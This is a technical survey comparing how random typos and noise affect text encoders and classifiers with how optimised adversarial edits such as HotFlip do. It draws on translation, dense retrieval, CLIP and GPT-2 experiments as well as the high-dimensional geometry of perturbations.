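Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, got more hopeful results by adding random deletions and insertions. They trained a German–English system on these together with substitutions and swaps, then tested it on text in which human misspellings affected 39 percent of the tokens. The BLEU score on this text rose from 12.5 to 23.3, and the score on clean text fell by less than a point.

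Deletions helped most. Used alone, they raised the score to 17.4, compared with 15.0 for insertions and 14.0 for swaps, while substitutions lowered it slightly to 12.0. The full mixture contained four times as much noise as each single type, so its larger gain may partly reflect the amount of noise. The benefit from deletions fits the German sample, in which missing letters were common. The results also cast some doubt on the many robustness tests that use only random substitutions, the one type of noise that did not help with human errors on its own.

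These experiments measure whether training on one kind of error helps with another, which is related to but not the same as whether a test on one kind predicts the result on another. The systems also read characters directly. In an encoder with subword tokens, a deletion and a substitution both change how the word is split, so the difference between them may be smaller.

Some departures from standard spelling are deliberate. Karpukhin and colleagues found no clear gain on Reddit posts, where writers use new words, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique". Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied offensive comments in *Perturbations in the Wild* and found writers who repeated letters ("diiirty"), hyphenated words ("de-pres-sion"), used capitals to make a point ("democRATs") and respelled words by sound ("republikan").

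Le and colleagues also checked how many machine-made misspellings people use. They took TextBugger, an attack designed to imitate human typos, and generated all its variants of certain offensive words. Of 244 variants of five common words, 51.6 percent had been written by at least 50 Reddit users. For a list of more than 3,000 words, only 7.1 percent of the variants appeared in a collection of 34 million news comments. Offensive words are an unusual sample because people have a reason to disguise them, but if anything, that should make odd spellings easier to find.

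### Misspelt search queries

The most practical evidence for text encoders comes from search. Zhuang, Shou and colleagues (2023), in *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval*, describe misspelt queries as a significant portion of commercial search engine traffic. Queries are also short, so one misspelt word can be a large part of the query.

Zhuang and Zuccon measured search quality with MRR@10. A query's score is 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the average score over all queries. With one random typo per query, the MRR@10 of a standard BERT encoder fell from 0.325 to 0.136. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, fell from 0.187 to 0.095. The encoder lost a larger share of its score but still scored higher than BM25.

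They then replaced BERT with CharacterBERT, which builds one vector for each word from its letters and so never splits a misspelt word. This alone raised the score on misspelt queries from 0.136 to 0.159, a smaller gain than CANINE's result might suggest. Changes to the training helped much more. Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) had earlier proposed putting typos into the training queries, which raised the standard encoder's score to 0.215. Their later method, self-teaching, trains the encoder to give passages the same scores for a misspelt query as for the correct one. Combined with CharacterBERT, it reached 0.263, while the score on clean queries stayed at 0.325.

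In these experiments, the same five typo generators produced both the training and the test errors. The results therefore show how well an encoder can learn a known kind of noise. Later methods still train on misspelt copies of the queries. The three that *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) compares with its own method differ mainly in the loss they apply to those copies.

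To test encoders on human errors, Zhuang and Zuccon built a dataset called DL-typo from 60 misspelt queries in AOL's search log, with corrected versions and human judgements of which passages were relevant. The errors are real, but their proportions are artificial, because Zhuang and Zuccon chose 15 queries for each of four types of typo that the random generators also produce. Real errors that the generators can't produce, such as a name spelt by ear with several wrong letters, are therefore missing or rare. Sixty queries are also too few to separate encoders with similar scores.

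Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found no large set of misspelt queries with relevance labels, so they simulated one. They gave each word a 20 percent chance of an error and picked the type of error at random from a set that included random character edits, keyboard slips and entries from a dictionary of common misspellings. Their results show that the position of the typo matters a great deal, but because they mixed the types, the results do not show which type best predicts human errors.

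On MS MARCO, the MRR@10 of Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas's basic encoder fell from 0.281 to 0.151 when typos could land on any word. It fell to 0.118 when typos landed only on words other than stopwords (common words such as "the" and "was"), and to 0.105 when they landed on phrases that the query shared with the relevant passage, often names. Even the encoder that the pair had trained to resist typos scored 0.228 with typos on any word and 0.176 with typos on the shared phrases. Typos also did more damage when the misspelt word was rarer in the training data.

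People probably misspell rare words and names more often than common words, so typos placed at random probably understate the harm that real ones do. Deleting the misspelt word is not a good remedy. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found that deletion works well for unimportant words, but for important words the basic encoder did better with the misspelling left in, presumably because some fragments of the misspelt word still carried its meaning.

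### Small edits and large changes in ranking

Cosine similarity can fail to show how much a trivial edit changes search results. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) tested seven versions of CLIP with 190 video-scene queries and about a million still images. Their edits were surface changes such as typos, punctuation and capitals; syntactic changes such as keeping only the nouns; and wording changes such as synonyms and paraphrases.

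Their first measure, instability, is 1 minus the overlap between the image rankings for the original and the edited query, with more weight on the top of the ranking. The second, the brittleness index, compares this with how far the query's vector moved:

brittleness = log(instability × average distance between queries / distance moved)

Suppose two different queries are 0.5 apart on average. A full stop moves a vector by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2, while a paraphrase moves it by 0.2 and causes an instability of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the brittleness is 2.3 for the full stop and 0.7 for the paraphrase. The paraphrase changes the ranking more, but the full stop changes it far more relative to how far it moves the vector.

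Tran and Rossetto found that syntactic edits and changes of wording caused the most instability in CLIP models, while surface edits, especially to punctuation and case, caused the most brittleness. Changes of case had no effect on the many models that first convert text to lower case. Of the two most stable and least brittle models, one had been fine-tuned against character-level edits and the other uses a large language model as its text encoder.

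The index exaggerates somewhat, because dividing by a very small distance gives a large number. Tran and Rossetto also compared each new ranking with the old one, not with human judgements of relevance. Among a million video frames, many are nearly identical, so a changed ranking may be just as good for the user. Even so, a tester who takes a cosine similarity of 0.99 as proof that nothing changed could miss a real change in the results. The safer test is to run the search with and without the full stop.

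### Choosing typos that predict real errors

Uniform character substitution at a rate of 10 percent is probably the least useful choice. A query of six five-letter words would contain three random wrong letters on average. This test is good for studying retokenisation, as Tao and colleagues did, but its score should not be used to predict performance on real users' queries. Keyboard typos model fast typing reasonably well, but they leave out missing letters and spelling by ear.

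The evidence is better for a mixture of deletions, insertions, swaps and substitutions, with about one error per query and most errors in content words. However, some of that evidence comes from translation systems, and the mixture leaves out phonetic misspellings. Lists of collected misspellings include these, but only for the words they cover, and the German list that Belinkov and Bisk used covered 1,344 words. A company with its own search log can do better by pairing misspelt queries with users' corrections and sampling errors as often as they occur, instead of taking equal numbers of each type.

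The test should also include any processing that runs before the encoder. Zhuang and Zuccon note that many search engines spell-check queries first. A spell-checker will catch many random typos, because they rarely form real words, but it may miss "apply" for "apple". In Belinkov and Bisk's test of Google Translate on human misspellings, spell-checking raised the French score only from 16.7 to 21.4, compared with 43.3 for clean text, and slightly lowered the Czech score. The encoder receives only the errors that remain after correction, and these may look quite different from the ones a typo generator produces.

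A forecast for real users should weight each error by how often people make it, which an attacker has no reason to do.

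## Why can average damage be small when the worst case is severe?

A single rare edit can determine the worst case while hardly affecting the average. Most of the theory about this gap comes from work on images, where every input number can change by any small amount. That theory explains the gap well, but text needs a different calculation.

### A linear score

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a class by the sign of the total:

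s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Adding a perturbation r to the input changes the score by w · r = |w| |r| cos θ, where θ is the angle between r and the weights w. An attacker who knows the weights makes r parallel to them, so cos θ is 1 (or −1, to lower the score) and the score changes by |w| |r|, the largest change possible for a perturbation of that length.

For a random direction, cos θ is usually close to zero. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along w, cos θ is the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d, and the typical size of cos θ is 1/√d. The standard BERT model uses 768 numbers per token, and √768 is about 27.7, so a random perturbation typically changes the score by about 1/28 as much as an aligned one of the same length.

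Drawing many random directions doesn't help much either, because the chance that any given one has at least half the effect of the aligned direction is at most e^(−d/8) in d dimensions. For d = 768, this bound is about 2 in 10⁴².

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves a theorem about this geometry that compares two distances. The adversarial distance is the length of the shortest perturbation that flips the class. The noise distance is the greatest length at which random perturbations flip the class with probability at most ε. For a linear classifier, the average noise distance is between √d / √(2 ln(2/ε)) and √d / √(1 − 12ε) times the average adversarial distance. In 2,500 dimensions, random noise must therefore be, on average, between 15 and 53 times as long as the attack before it flips the class more than 1 percent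 of the time.

They also measured the gap on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 4s from 5s, using images scaled to length 1. The adversarial distance averaged 0.08 and the noise distance 0.97, so the noise had to be almost as long as the image. Two classifiers with curved boundaries were harder to attack but had similar gaps, about 11-fold and 10-fold.

In high dimensions, a model may be able to withstand noise with almost no extra error. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) examines linear regression on normally distributed data, where the model must withstand all but a small, fixed fraction of perturbations. The extra error from this requirement shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, but the extra error from having to withstand every perturbation does not. In that setting, a good score under noise is very weak evidence that a model resists attack.

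### Searching one percent of the dimensions

An attacker does not have to find the ideal direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied attackers who can only combine m randomly drawn directions, in any proportions, and so can only search a random m-dimensional subspace S. With m = 1 the attacker can only move along one random line, which the paper defines as random noise, and with m = d, the dimension of the input space, the attacker can search everywhere.

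Let r* be the shortest perturbation that changes the class, and r*_S the shortest one within S. For a linear classifier, with high probability,

|r*_S| ≈ √(d/m) |r*|

This happens because only the part of w inside the subspace helps the attacker. A random subspace captures on average m/d of the squared length of w, so about √(m/d) of its length. To change the score by the same amount, the attacker needs a perturbation √(d/m) times as long. The approximation is good when m is at least a few hundred and rougher for a single random direction.

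For an image network with 150,528 input numbers, a common size, random noise must be about √150,528, or 388, times as long as the best attack to have the same effect. If the attacker can search a random 1 percent of the dimensions, d/m is 100 and the perturbation needs to be only about 10 times as long as the best attack. Fawzi and colleagues describe this kind of perturbation as "mostly random and only mildly adversarial", yet it removes most of the protection that high dimension gives against noise. They tested the 1 percent case on four trained image networks and found average ratios of 10.4 to 11.0.

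Those networks are not linear, so the theorem needs a further condition. Noise must be much larger than an attack to reach the boundary between two classes, and over that distance a curved boundary may bend towards the input or away from it. Fawzi and colleagues define the boundary's curvature as 1/R, where R is the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary at any point, from either side, without crossing it. Their result requires R to be at least about 5d/m times the adversarial distance. That factor is 500 when the attacker searches 1 percent of the dimensions, and more than 750,000 for pure noise in 150,528 dimensions. They could not measure R directly, but in two-dimensional slices the boundaries looked nearly flat, except where the boundaries of different classes met.

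Noise was also weak in later experiments, but the results suggest that boundaries are not flat over long distances. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to separate pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images with 3,072 numbers each. For a typical pair, they could successfully attack 90 percent of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable images and counted how many images the network misclassified at least once. With noise up to twice as long as the attack, the network misclassified 0.17 percent of them. This rose to 2.6 percent at five times the length and 41 percent at ten times.

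If the boundaries were flat, only about one image in 33,000 should have failed at ten times the length. So either the boundaries bend towards the images or the attack missed shorter perturbations. Either way, √d poorly predicts the effect of large perturbations, and edits to text are usually large.

### Why the formula does not carry over to text

An attacker who replaces a token can only swap one row of the embedding table for another, so they cannot freely choose the direction and length of the change. BERT's lower-case vocabulary offers only 30,521 other rows. Suppose that these swaps all had the same length and pointed in random directions in 768 dimensions. The best of them would have a cos θ of about 0.15, giving the attacker 15 percent of the effect of a perfectly aligned change. That is about four times the effect of a typical swap, whereas a perfectly aligned change would have about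 28 times the effect. Real embedding rows are not randomly arranged, so the true figure will differ, but being limited to the vocabulary clearly removes much of an attacker's advantage.

The swaps are also large. An image attack can add a tiny amount to every pixel, whereas replacing "refund" with "glacier" swaps one entire row for an unrelated one. A linear approximation to the encoder may be badly wrong over a change that large.

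In the linear model, noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, and the average change is zero. In the other model, the score is the similarity between the edited text's vector and the clean text's vector. This similarity is 1 before any edit and can't go higher, so random edits do some damage on average, and the worst case is a smaller multiple of that average.

### The average and the maximum of 610,420 replacements

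A better model for text lists all the allowed edits and gives each one a damage score, such as the loss of cosine similarity the edit causes. Average-case damage is the mean of these scores, and worst-case damage is the maximum.

A text of 20 tokens has 610,420 possible single-token edits, because each position has 30,521 possible replacements. If the damage scores of these edits are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the largest will be about μ + 4.8σ. For example, if the mean loss of similarity is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.01, the worst edit reduces similarity by about 0.078, or 2.6 times the average.

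The maximum rises very slowly as the list gets longer. A text of 200 tokens has ten times as many single replacements, but the expected maximum only rises from 4.8 to 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. An attacker therefore gains a lot from a small search. The worst of 500 random replacements is about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.060 in the example. That is nearly two thirds of the advantage of a full search, after trying less than 0.1 percent of the list. Gradients can make the search more efficient.

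Both assumptions are doubtful. The scores are unlikely to be independent, because all the edits at one position remove the same token. If the damage depended only on which token was lost, the list would contain only 20 different values, and the maximum would be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. If the position and the new token had additive effects that each contributed half of the variance, the maximum would be about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean. Dependence therefore reduces the attacker's advantage, but not necessarily by much.

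The assumption of a normal distribution matters more. Very large values are more common in an exponential distribution. If the scores followed one with the same mean of 0.03, the largest of 610,420 independent scores would be about 0.42, or 14 times the mean. An encoder with either distribution could get the same average score in a noise test. Telling the two distributions apart requires information about the rarest and most harmful edits, which a small random sample will probably miss.

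Requiring edits to preserve meaning leaves fewer candidate edits and lowers their mean damage. Suppose each of the 20 tokens has ten acceptable synonyms, and the damage from substituting them has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The worst of these 200 edits would do about 0.024 damage, less than the 0.03 average for an unrestricted random replacement.

### Several edits at once

An attacker who makes several edits can choose a harmful replacement for each one, whereas random noise mixes harmful replacements with mild ones. Suppose the edits fall at k fixed positions, their effects add up, and the damage from a random replacement has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Noise then does kμ of damage on average, with a standard deviation of only √k × σ because high and low draws partly cancel out. The attacker picks the worst replacement at each position, about 4.1 standard deviations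 above the mean, and does k(μ + 4.1σ) of damage in total.

With the same mean of 0.03 and standard deviation of 0.01, the figures are:

| Edits | Average damage from noise | Standard deviation of noise | Damage from the attack | Gap in standard deviations of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.010 | 0.07 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.022 | 0.36 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.032 | 0.71 | 13 |

The ratio of attack to noise stays at about 2.4, but the absolute difference grows from 0.04 to 0.41, and the number of standard deviations by which the attack exceeds ordinary noise grows with √k. The √d in the linear model has the same cause. The attacker there sets d input numbers so that all their effects point the same way, while random changes mostly cancel out. An attacker may have 150,000 such choices in an image but only five in a text.

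The combined damage from several edits is not always the sum of their separate effects. Similarity has a lower limit, so if random noise has already destroyed most of a text, an attacker can do little more damage. The gap between average and worst-case damage is therefore probably widest when the edit budget leaves most of the text intact.

Some edits do more damage together than separately. Suppose a 20-token complaint contains both "refund" and "reimbursement". Replacing one may hardly move the vector because the other still carries the meaning, but replacing both could move it a long way. A random choice of two positions has a 1 in 190 chance of picking that pair, while an attacker who tries every pair will find it. In such a case, adding up the effects of single edits would understate the worst case.

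### What can be proved about the vector

For some simple methods of turning text into vectors, researchers can prove a limit on the damage from any edit, including the worst one. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau, 2023) gives such limits for three methods. It counts edits using the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two token lists of the same length differ.

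Concatenation, the simplest method, places the tokens' embedding rows end to end in one long vector. If k tokens change, the vector moves by at most √k times the largest distance between any two rows in the embedding table. An attacker moves the vector most by replacing each of these tokens with the one whose row is farthest from the original.

TF-IDF, an older method used in search, gives each word in the dictionary one entry in the vector. The entry is the word's share of the document multiplied by its rarity v, the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. In a document of T words, replacing k of them moves the vector by at most

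4 · m_max · v_max · k / T

Here m_max is the number of times the document's most common word occurs, and v_max is the highest rarity in the dictionary. Doubling the document's length halves the limit if the other quantities stay the same.

This limit can be too loose to be useful. For five replacements in a 200-word document, with m_max = 10 and v_max = 7, the limit is 7, although the original vector can be at most about 1.6 long. A direct argument gives a tighter limit. Replacing one word changes two entries, each by at most v_max/T, so k replacements move the vector by at most √2 · v_max · k / T, however an attacker chooses them. In the example, this is 0.25.

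The third method, doc2vec, is harder to analyse because it solves a small optimisation problem for each new document. Catellier and colleagues prove that the vector moves by at most a constant times k/T if k/T is small enough and the model's weights meet some technical conditions. The constant depends on the model, so the result mainly shows how the bound changes with k and T.

Their experiments use random noise as a substitute for a worst-case search. For TF-IDF, they took opening passages of different lengths from film reviews, replaced five randomly chosen words with random ones, and repeated this several times. They used the largest movement of the TF-IDF vector as an estimate of the worst case. This estimate shrank as the passages got longer, as the theorem predicts. So few random draws could easily have missed a few special words that broke the pattern, but the proof rules such words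 out.

None of the three methods is a transformer encoder. The result for concatenation applies to the input of a transformer's first layer, so replacing k tokens can only change that input by a limited amount. Later layers can amplify that change, and Catellier and colleagues prove nothing about those layers. Document length is also a less certain protection for a transformer, because attention can give one token most of the weight, whereas in TF-IDF each occurrence of a word counts for 1/T of the document.

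### Do noise errors and adversarial errors share a cause?

The arguments so far suggest that noise tests reveal little about attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use much the same geometry to argue that errors under noise and adversarial examples are closely connected. They argue that if a classifier makes any errors under noise, we should expect errors very close to the clean input.

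They start with a linear classifier and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every input number. If the classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, the distance from the clean input to the nearest error is exactly

distance = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1 percent, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error is 0.23 away. In a CIFAR-10 image, that noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The nearest error is therefore 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

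The same √d gap also makes noise informative. Noise does far less harm than an attack of the same length, but its error rate can be used to estimate how short an attack could be. Ford and colleagues tested this on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large set of photographs. For most images, the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find was close to the linear prediction. In two detailed examples, the predicted distances were 0.081 and 0.246, and the attacks found errors at 0.159 and 0.189, respectively.

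They also use a theorem that holds for any classifier, however curved its boundaries. If the error rate under normally distributed noise is μ, at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound applies to distances from the noisy images, so it does not guarantee an error equally close to the clean image.

Noise is also useful for checking defences. Several published defences had seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attacks relied on. Ford and colleagues found that none of them improved accuracy under noise, so testing with noise would have given researchers an early reason to doubt them. The test can also cast doubt on a defence that does help. One handwritten-digit network trained on adversarial examples resisted small attacks better but was no better under noise.

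Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) dispute how far the connection extends. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, they consider a wider range of image changes, including blur, rotation and loss of contrast, and conclude that resistance to these is independent of resistance to attacks. Both papers can be largely right, because the formula applies to normally distributed noise, not to changes such as rotation. Ford and colleagues themselves found that training on adversarial examples lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast changes from 85.7 to 55.3 percent.

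In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. With almost unlimited training data, ordinary test errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial errors could be almost anywhere and were often obvious mistakes. This suggests the two kinds of error have partly different causes. Yet training with noise removed most of the adversarial errors, and those that remained resembled the ordinary ones.

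Ford and colleagues found that training with random noise gave a moderate benefit against attacks. Sutton and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, even large amounts of noise did not make their networks much harder to attack, and that training with noise greatly reduced accuracy. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the task and the network, so success on one is weak evidence about another.

Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which noise does expose the weakness. If typical inputs lie almost on the boundary, random perturbations push them across it with a probability that does not shrink as the number of dimensions grows. Similarly, when two documents have nearly equal scores for a search query, almost any edit to the query may swap their order, so an attacker's edits would have little advantage over random typos.

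### What the shared-cause argument implies for text

Random and chosen misspellings plausibly do harm for the same reason, since both make the tokeniser split a word into fragments. An encoder that handles fragments better should therefore be somewhat more robust to both. The chosen misspelling may still do much more harm, because an attacker can pick the word and the fragments.

The distance formula does not apply to text, since a typo has no σ and tokens cannot change by small amounts. A weaker version does hold for random token replacement. Suppose a tester replaces each of T tokens independently with a fixed probability, and a fraction μ of the resulting texts cause a failure, such as a cosine similarity below 0.7. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits how far the noisy texts are from failure. On average, the number of further replacements needed to turn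 a noisy text into a failing one is at most

√(T ln(1/μ) / 2)

With a failure rate of 1 percent, this bound is 6.8 tokens for a 20-token text, or about a third of the text, and 21.5 tokens for a 200-token text, or about a tenth. In the CIFAR-10 example, the corresponding distance was only 4 percent of the length of the noise. A 1 percent failure rate under noise therefore guarantees very little about nearby failures for a short query. The true distance may be much smaller, but only a search can show whether it is. The inequality also does not account for meaning, so the nearest failure may be a text that means something else.

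## How much more damage does an optimised edit do than a random one?

Two encoders can lose the same amount on average from random single-token edits, while the worst edit does 2.6 times the average damage on one and 14 times on the other. We cannot determine from theory which ratio is closer to that of a trained network, so researchers have to measure it by running an attack and random edits on the same texts. The result depends on how thoroughly the attack searches and how many random edits are tried.

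### HotFlip's estimate

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gave attackers a way to find harmful replacements with little compute. Trying all 610,420 single-token edits to a 20-token text would take 610,420 runs of the model. HotFlip estimates the effect of every edit from one run and one gradient computation.

The gradient g at a position shows how fast the loss J would rise if each number in that position's embedding row increased slightly. Replacing token a with token b changes the row from e_a to e_b, so the estimated change in the loss is

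ΔJ ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

Suppose that each row has only two numbers, the current token's row e_a is (0.3, 0.5), and g is (2, −1). A candidate with the row (0.6, 0.1) differs from e_a by (0.3, −0.4), so the estimated rise in loss is 0.6 + 0.4, or 1.0. The attacker prefers it to a candidate with the row (0.1, 0.4), which differs by (−0.2, −0.1) and should lower the loss by 0.3. Since e_a · g is the same for every candidate at a position, the attacker can rank the whole vocabulary there by multiplying the embedding table by g once.

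Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the formula for characters. Their classifier receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. The estimate is the gradient's entry for the new character minus its entry for the old one. The formula also handles insertions and deletions, by treating each as a series of character changes, since both shift every later letter in the word.

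To make several edits, HotFlip uses a beam search. It keeps the ten most promising partly edited texts, computes a new gradient for each, and extends them by one more edit. Later variants, including the attack in *How Perturbations Propagate*, use the formula only to pick candidate replacements. They then run the model on each candidate text and keep the replacement that does the most harm. This extra step, which HotFlip lacks, makes up for the formula's inaccuracy over a change as large as a token swap.

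Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level news classifier with a budget of 10 percent of the characters in each article, barring edits that produced another vocabulary word. The attack changed only 4.2 percent of the characters on average, and it fooled the classifier on more than 90 percent of articles even when success required at least 90 percent confidence in the wrong topic. A baseline that tried random characters instead of using the gradient succeeded less often. That baseline still used the classifier's outputs to choose edits greedily, so it was a weak attack, stronger than plain noise.

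Tight limits on edits can remove most of the attacker's options. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to whole words, they required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original and a similar embedding. With one or two swaps, the attack fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 texts, 2 percent of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

### A matched comparison on six language models

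*How Perturbations Propagate* compares HotFlip-style edits with random ones on 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. The attack picks 5 or 30 percent of the positions at random, which is 6 or 38 tokens in a 128-token passage. At each position in turn, it tries 50 shortlisted tokens and makes a change only if the loss rises. The matched random control edits only the positions that the attack changed.

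The loss is again the negative log-likelihood per token, which was 3.92 on clean text for the smallest GPT-2.

| Model | Attack, 5% | Random, 5% | Attack, 30% | Random, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 | 4.81 | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 | 4.54 | 9.87 | 8.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 | 4.38 | 10.68 | 8.35 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 | 4.29 | 10.34 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 | 4.22 | 10.09 | 8.87 |
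| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 | 3.92 | 9.80 | 8.61 |

For the smallest GPT-2, choosing the token by optimisation raised the loss roughly 1.5 times as much as drawing it at random. At 5 percent, the attack raised the loss by 1.46 and the random control raised it by 0.89, a ratio of about 1.6. At 30 percent, the rises were 7.11 and 4.60, a ratio of about 1.5.

The attack did more damage than the control on every model at both rates. The difference was similar across models at 5 percent, between 0.53 and 0.65, but at 30 percent it ranged from 1.19 to 2.51. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference this consistent over 300 passages. The difference is less clear for a single passage, because at 5 percent the loss varies between passages about as much as it differs between attack and control.

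Random replacement had to change more tokens than the attack to do the same damage. Replacing half of all tokens at random raised the smallest GPT-2's loss to 10.24, still less than the attack achieved by replacing 30 percent. Interpolation suggests that attacking 5 percent of the tokens was about as harmful as replacing 8 or 9 percent at random.

The ratio also depends on the measure. *How Perturbations Propagate* measures the edit distance between each model's continuations of the clean and the altered text, scaled from 0 to 1. At the 5 percent replacement rate, the distance for the smallest GPT-2 was 0.25 under attack and 0.18 under random replacement, a ratio of 1.4. At 30 percent, the distances were 0.64 and 0.57, a ratio of 1.1. Random noise had already changed more than half of the continuation, so the attack had less left to change. Cosine similarity also has a lower limit, which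 can shrink the gap for encoders in the same way.

The attack also disturbed the hidden vectors of the smallest GPT-2 more than the random control did. At 30 percent, the attacked text's vectors were less similar to the clean text's, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities within two sets of vectors. The attack also caused a larger rise in estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. These results don't establish that the attack causes a different kind of disturbance, because random noise at a higher rate might produce the same internal changes. Testing that would require comparing attack and noise at equal loss, but this experiment matched their positions instead.

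The models also rank differently under random noise than under attack. At 30 percent, the two Qwen models had the highest losses of the six under random replacement and two of the three lowest under attack. This reversal is weak evidence, because losses per token are not strictly comparable between models with different tokenisers. The four GPT-2 models share a tokeniser, and among them XL had the lowest loss under noise and Medium had the lowest under attack.

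### How strong was the attack?

The ratio of 1.5 applies to one attack with particular settings. *How Perturbations Propagate* also varies the length of the shortlist, using the smallest GPT-2 at the 30 percent rate. The loss reached 8.91 with one candidate per position, about 9.8 with five, 11.03 with 50 and 11.65 with 100. These increases in loss were 1.1, 1.3, 1.5 and 1.7 times the increase from the same random control. The paper used 50 candidates as a compromise between strength and computing time. Doubling the list still added 0.6 to the loss, so an even longer one would probably have widened the gap further.

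With a single candidate, the attack did surprisingly poorly. The token that the gradient formula rated most harmful raised the loss only 0.39 more than a random token did. This comparison is slightly biased against the formula, because the attack leaves a position unchanged when its one candidate does not help, and so may have made fewer edits. With 50 candidates, the attack seems to have found a harmful token at almost every position, since the loss in its control condition, 8.52, is close to the 8.57 that came from replacing 30 percent of tokens. Even so, most of the attack's advantage appears only when it runs the model on many candidates and keeps the most harmful one.

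The control draws one random token per position, while the attack tries 50 chosen using the gradient, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gradient from the effect of the extra tries. If the damage from random tokens is normally distributed, then even without the gradient, the most damaging of 50 random tokens should do about 2.2 standard deviations more damage than average. A second control that kept the most damaging of 50 random tokens would show how much the gradient adds beyond the extra tries.

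Picking positions at random further weakens the attack. Experiments on BERT show that the harm depends on which words are edited. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) added typos to texts for sentiment analysis and question answering, and found that typos in informative words did more damage. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas found the same for search queries, where typos in words shared with the relevant passage were the most harmful. An attacker who knows this can avoid editing words like "the". The attack on GPT-2 also never revisits a token, although a later change may have made a different choice for that token better.

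Two other features of the experiment, however, make the attack look more damaging. The attack can use any token in the vocabulary, while an attacker who has to keep the text readable would have far fewer options. It can also raise the loss partly by inserting tokens that are hard to predict, without disturbing how the model handles the rest of the passage.

### What is missing for encoders

All six models are decoders, not encoders. A brief search found no published experiment that compares an optimised token with a random one at the same position in a text encoder. *Adv-BERT* comes closest, but its result about informative words compares different positions. Sun and colleagues also found that mistyped letters did more damage than inserted or deleted ones, but that result compares kinds of typo. Neither comparison shows how much damage searching for the worst edit adds.

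At each chosen position, the experiment would compare the attack's token with a single random token and with the most damaging of 50 random tokens. This would take little compute. However, if the loss is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the clean vector, it is at its minimum on the clean text, so the gradient there is zero. HotFlip's formula then estimates 0 for every replacement and cannot rank them. The attacker can avoid this by making one random replacement first, or by aiming for the vector of some other text.

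It is hard to guess whether the ratio would be larger or smaller than 1.5. An encoder that averages its token vectors may dilute the effect of a single bad token. But the whole loss would come from the movement of the encoder's vector. It would not include the difficulty of predicting odd tokens, which adds to the damage from both random and chosen edits.

### One draw, the worst of many, and search

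Testers sometimes try many random edits and report the worst result, hoping to get closer to the damage an optimised attack would do. How close they get depends on what they do between tries.

A single random edit is a plain noise test, and its expected damage is the average over the noise distribution. In a worst-of-n test, the tester makes n separate random edits to the same clean text and reports the most harmful. The edits are independent of each other, so the result still describes the noise distribution, but further into its tail. A random search changes one token at a time, keeps the change if the loss rises, and continues from the edited text. It needs no gradient, but it is an attack because it uses the model's output to find more harmful edits.

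The earlier example shows the difference. It has ten replacements at fixed positions, and their effects add up. Each does 0.03 damage on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Procedure | Runs of the model | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| One random edit | 1 | 0.30 |
| Worst of 500 random edits | 500 | 0.40 |
| 50 random tokens per position, worst kept | 500 | 0.52 |
| Every vocabulary token per position, worst kept | 305,210 | 0.71 |

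The second and third procedures use the same number of runs, and neither uses a gradient. Redrawing all ten tokens together rarely helps much, because a draw with a very harmful token at one position usually has ordinary ones at the others. Searching one position at a time lets the attacker find a harmful token for each. To match the third procedure by redrawing all ten tokens, a tester would need a draw more than seven standard deviations above the mean, which would take over a trillion tries.

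When the edit covers a single position, the second and third procedures are the same. As the budget allows more tokens, the worst of many random draws becomes less informative about an attack.

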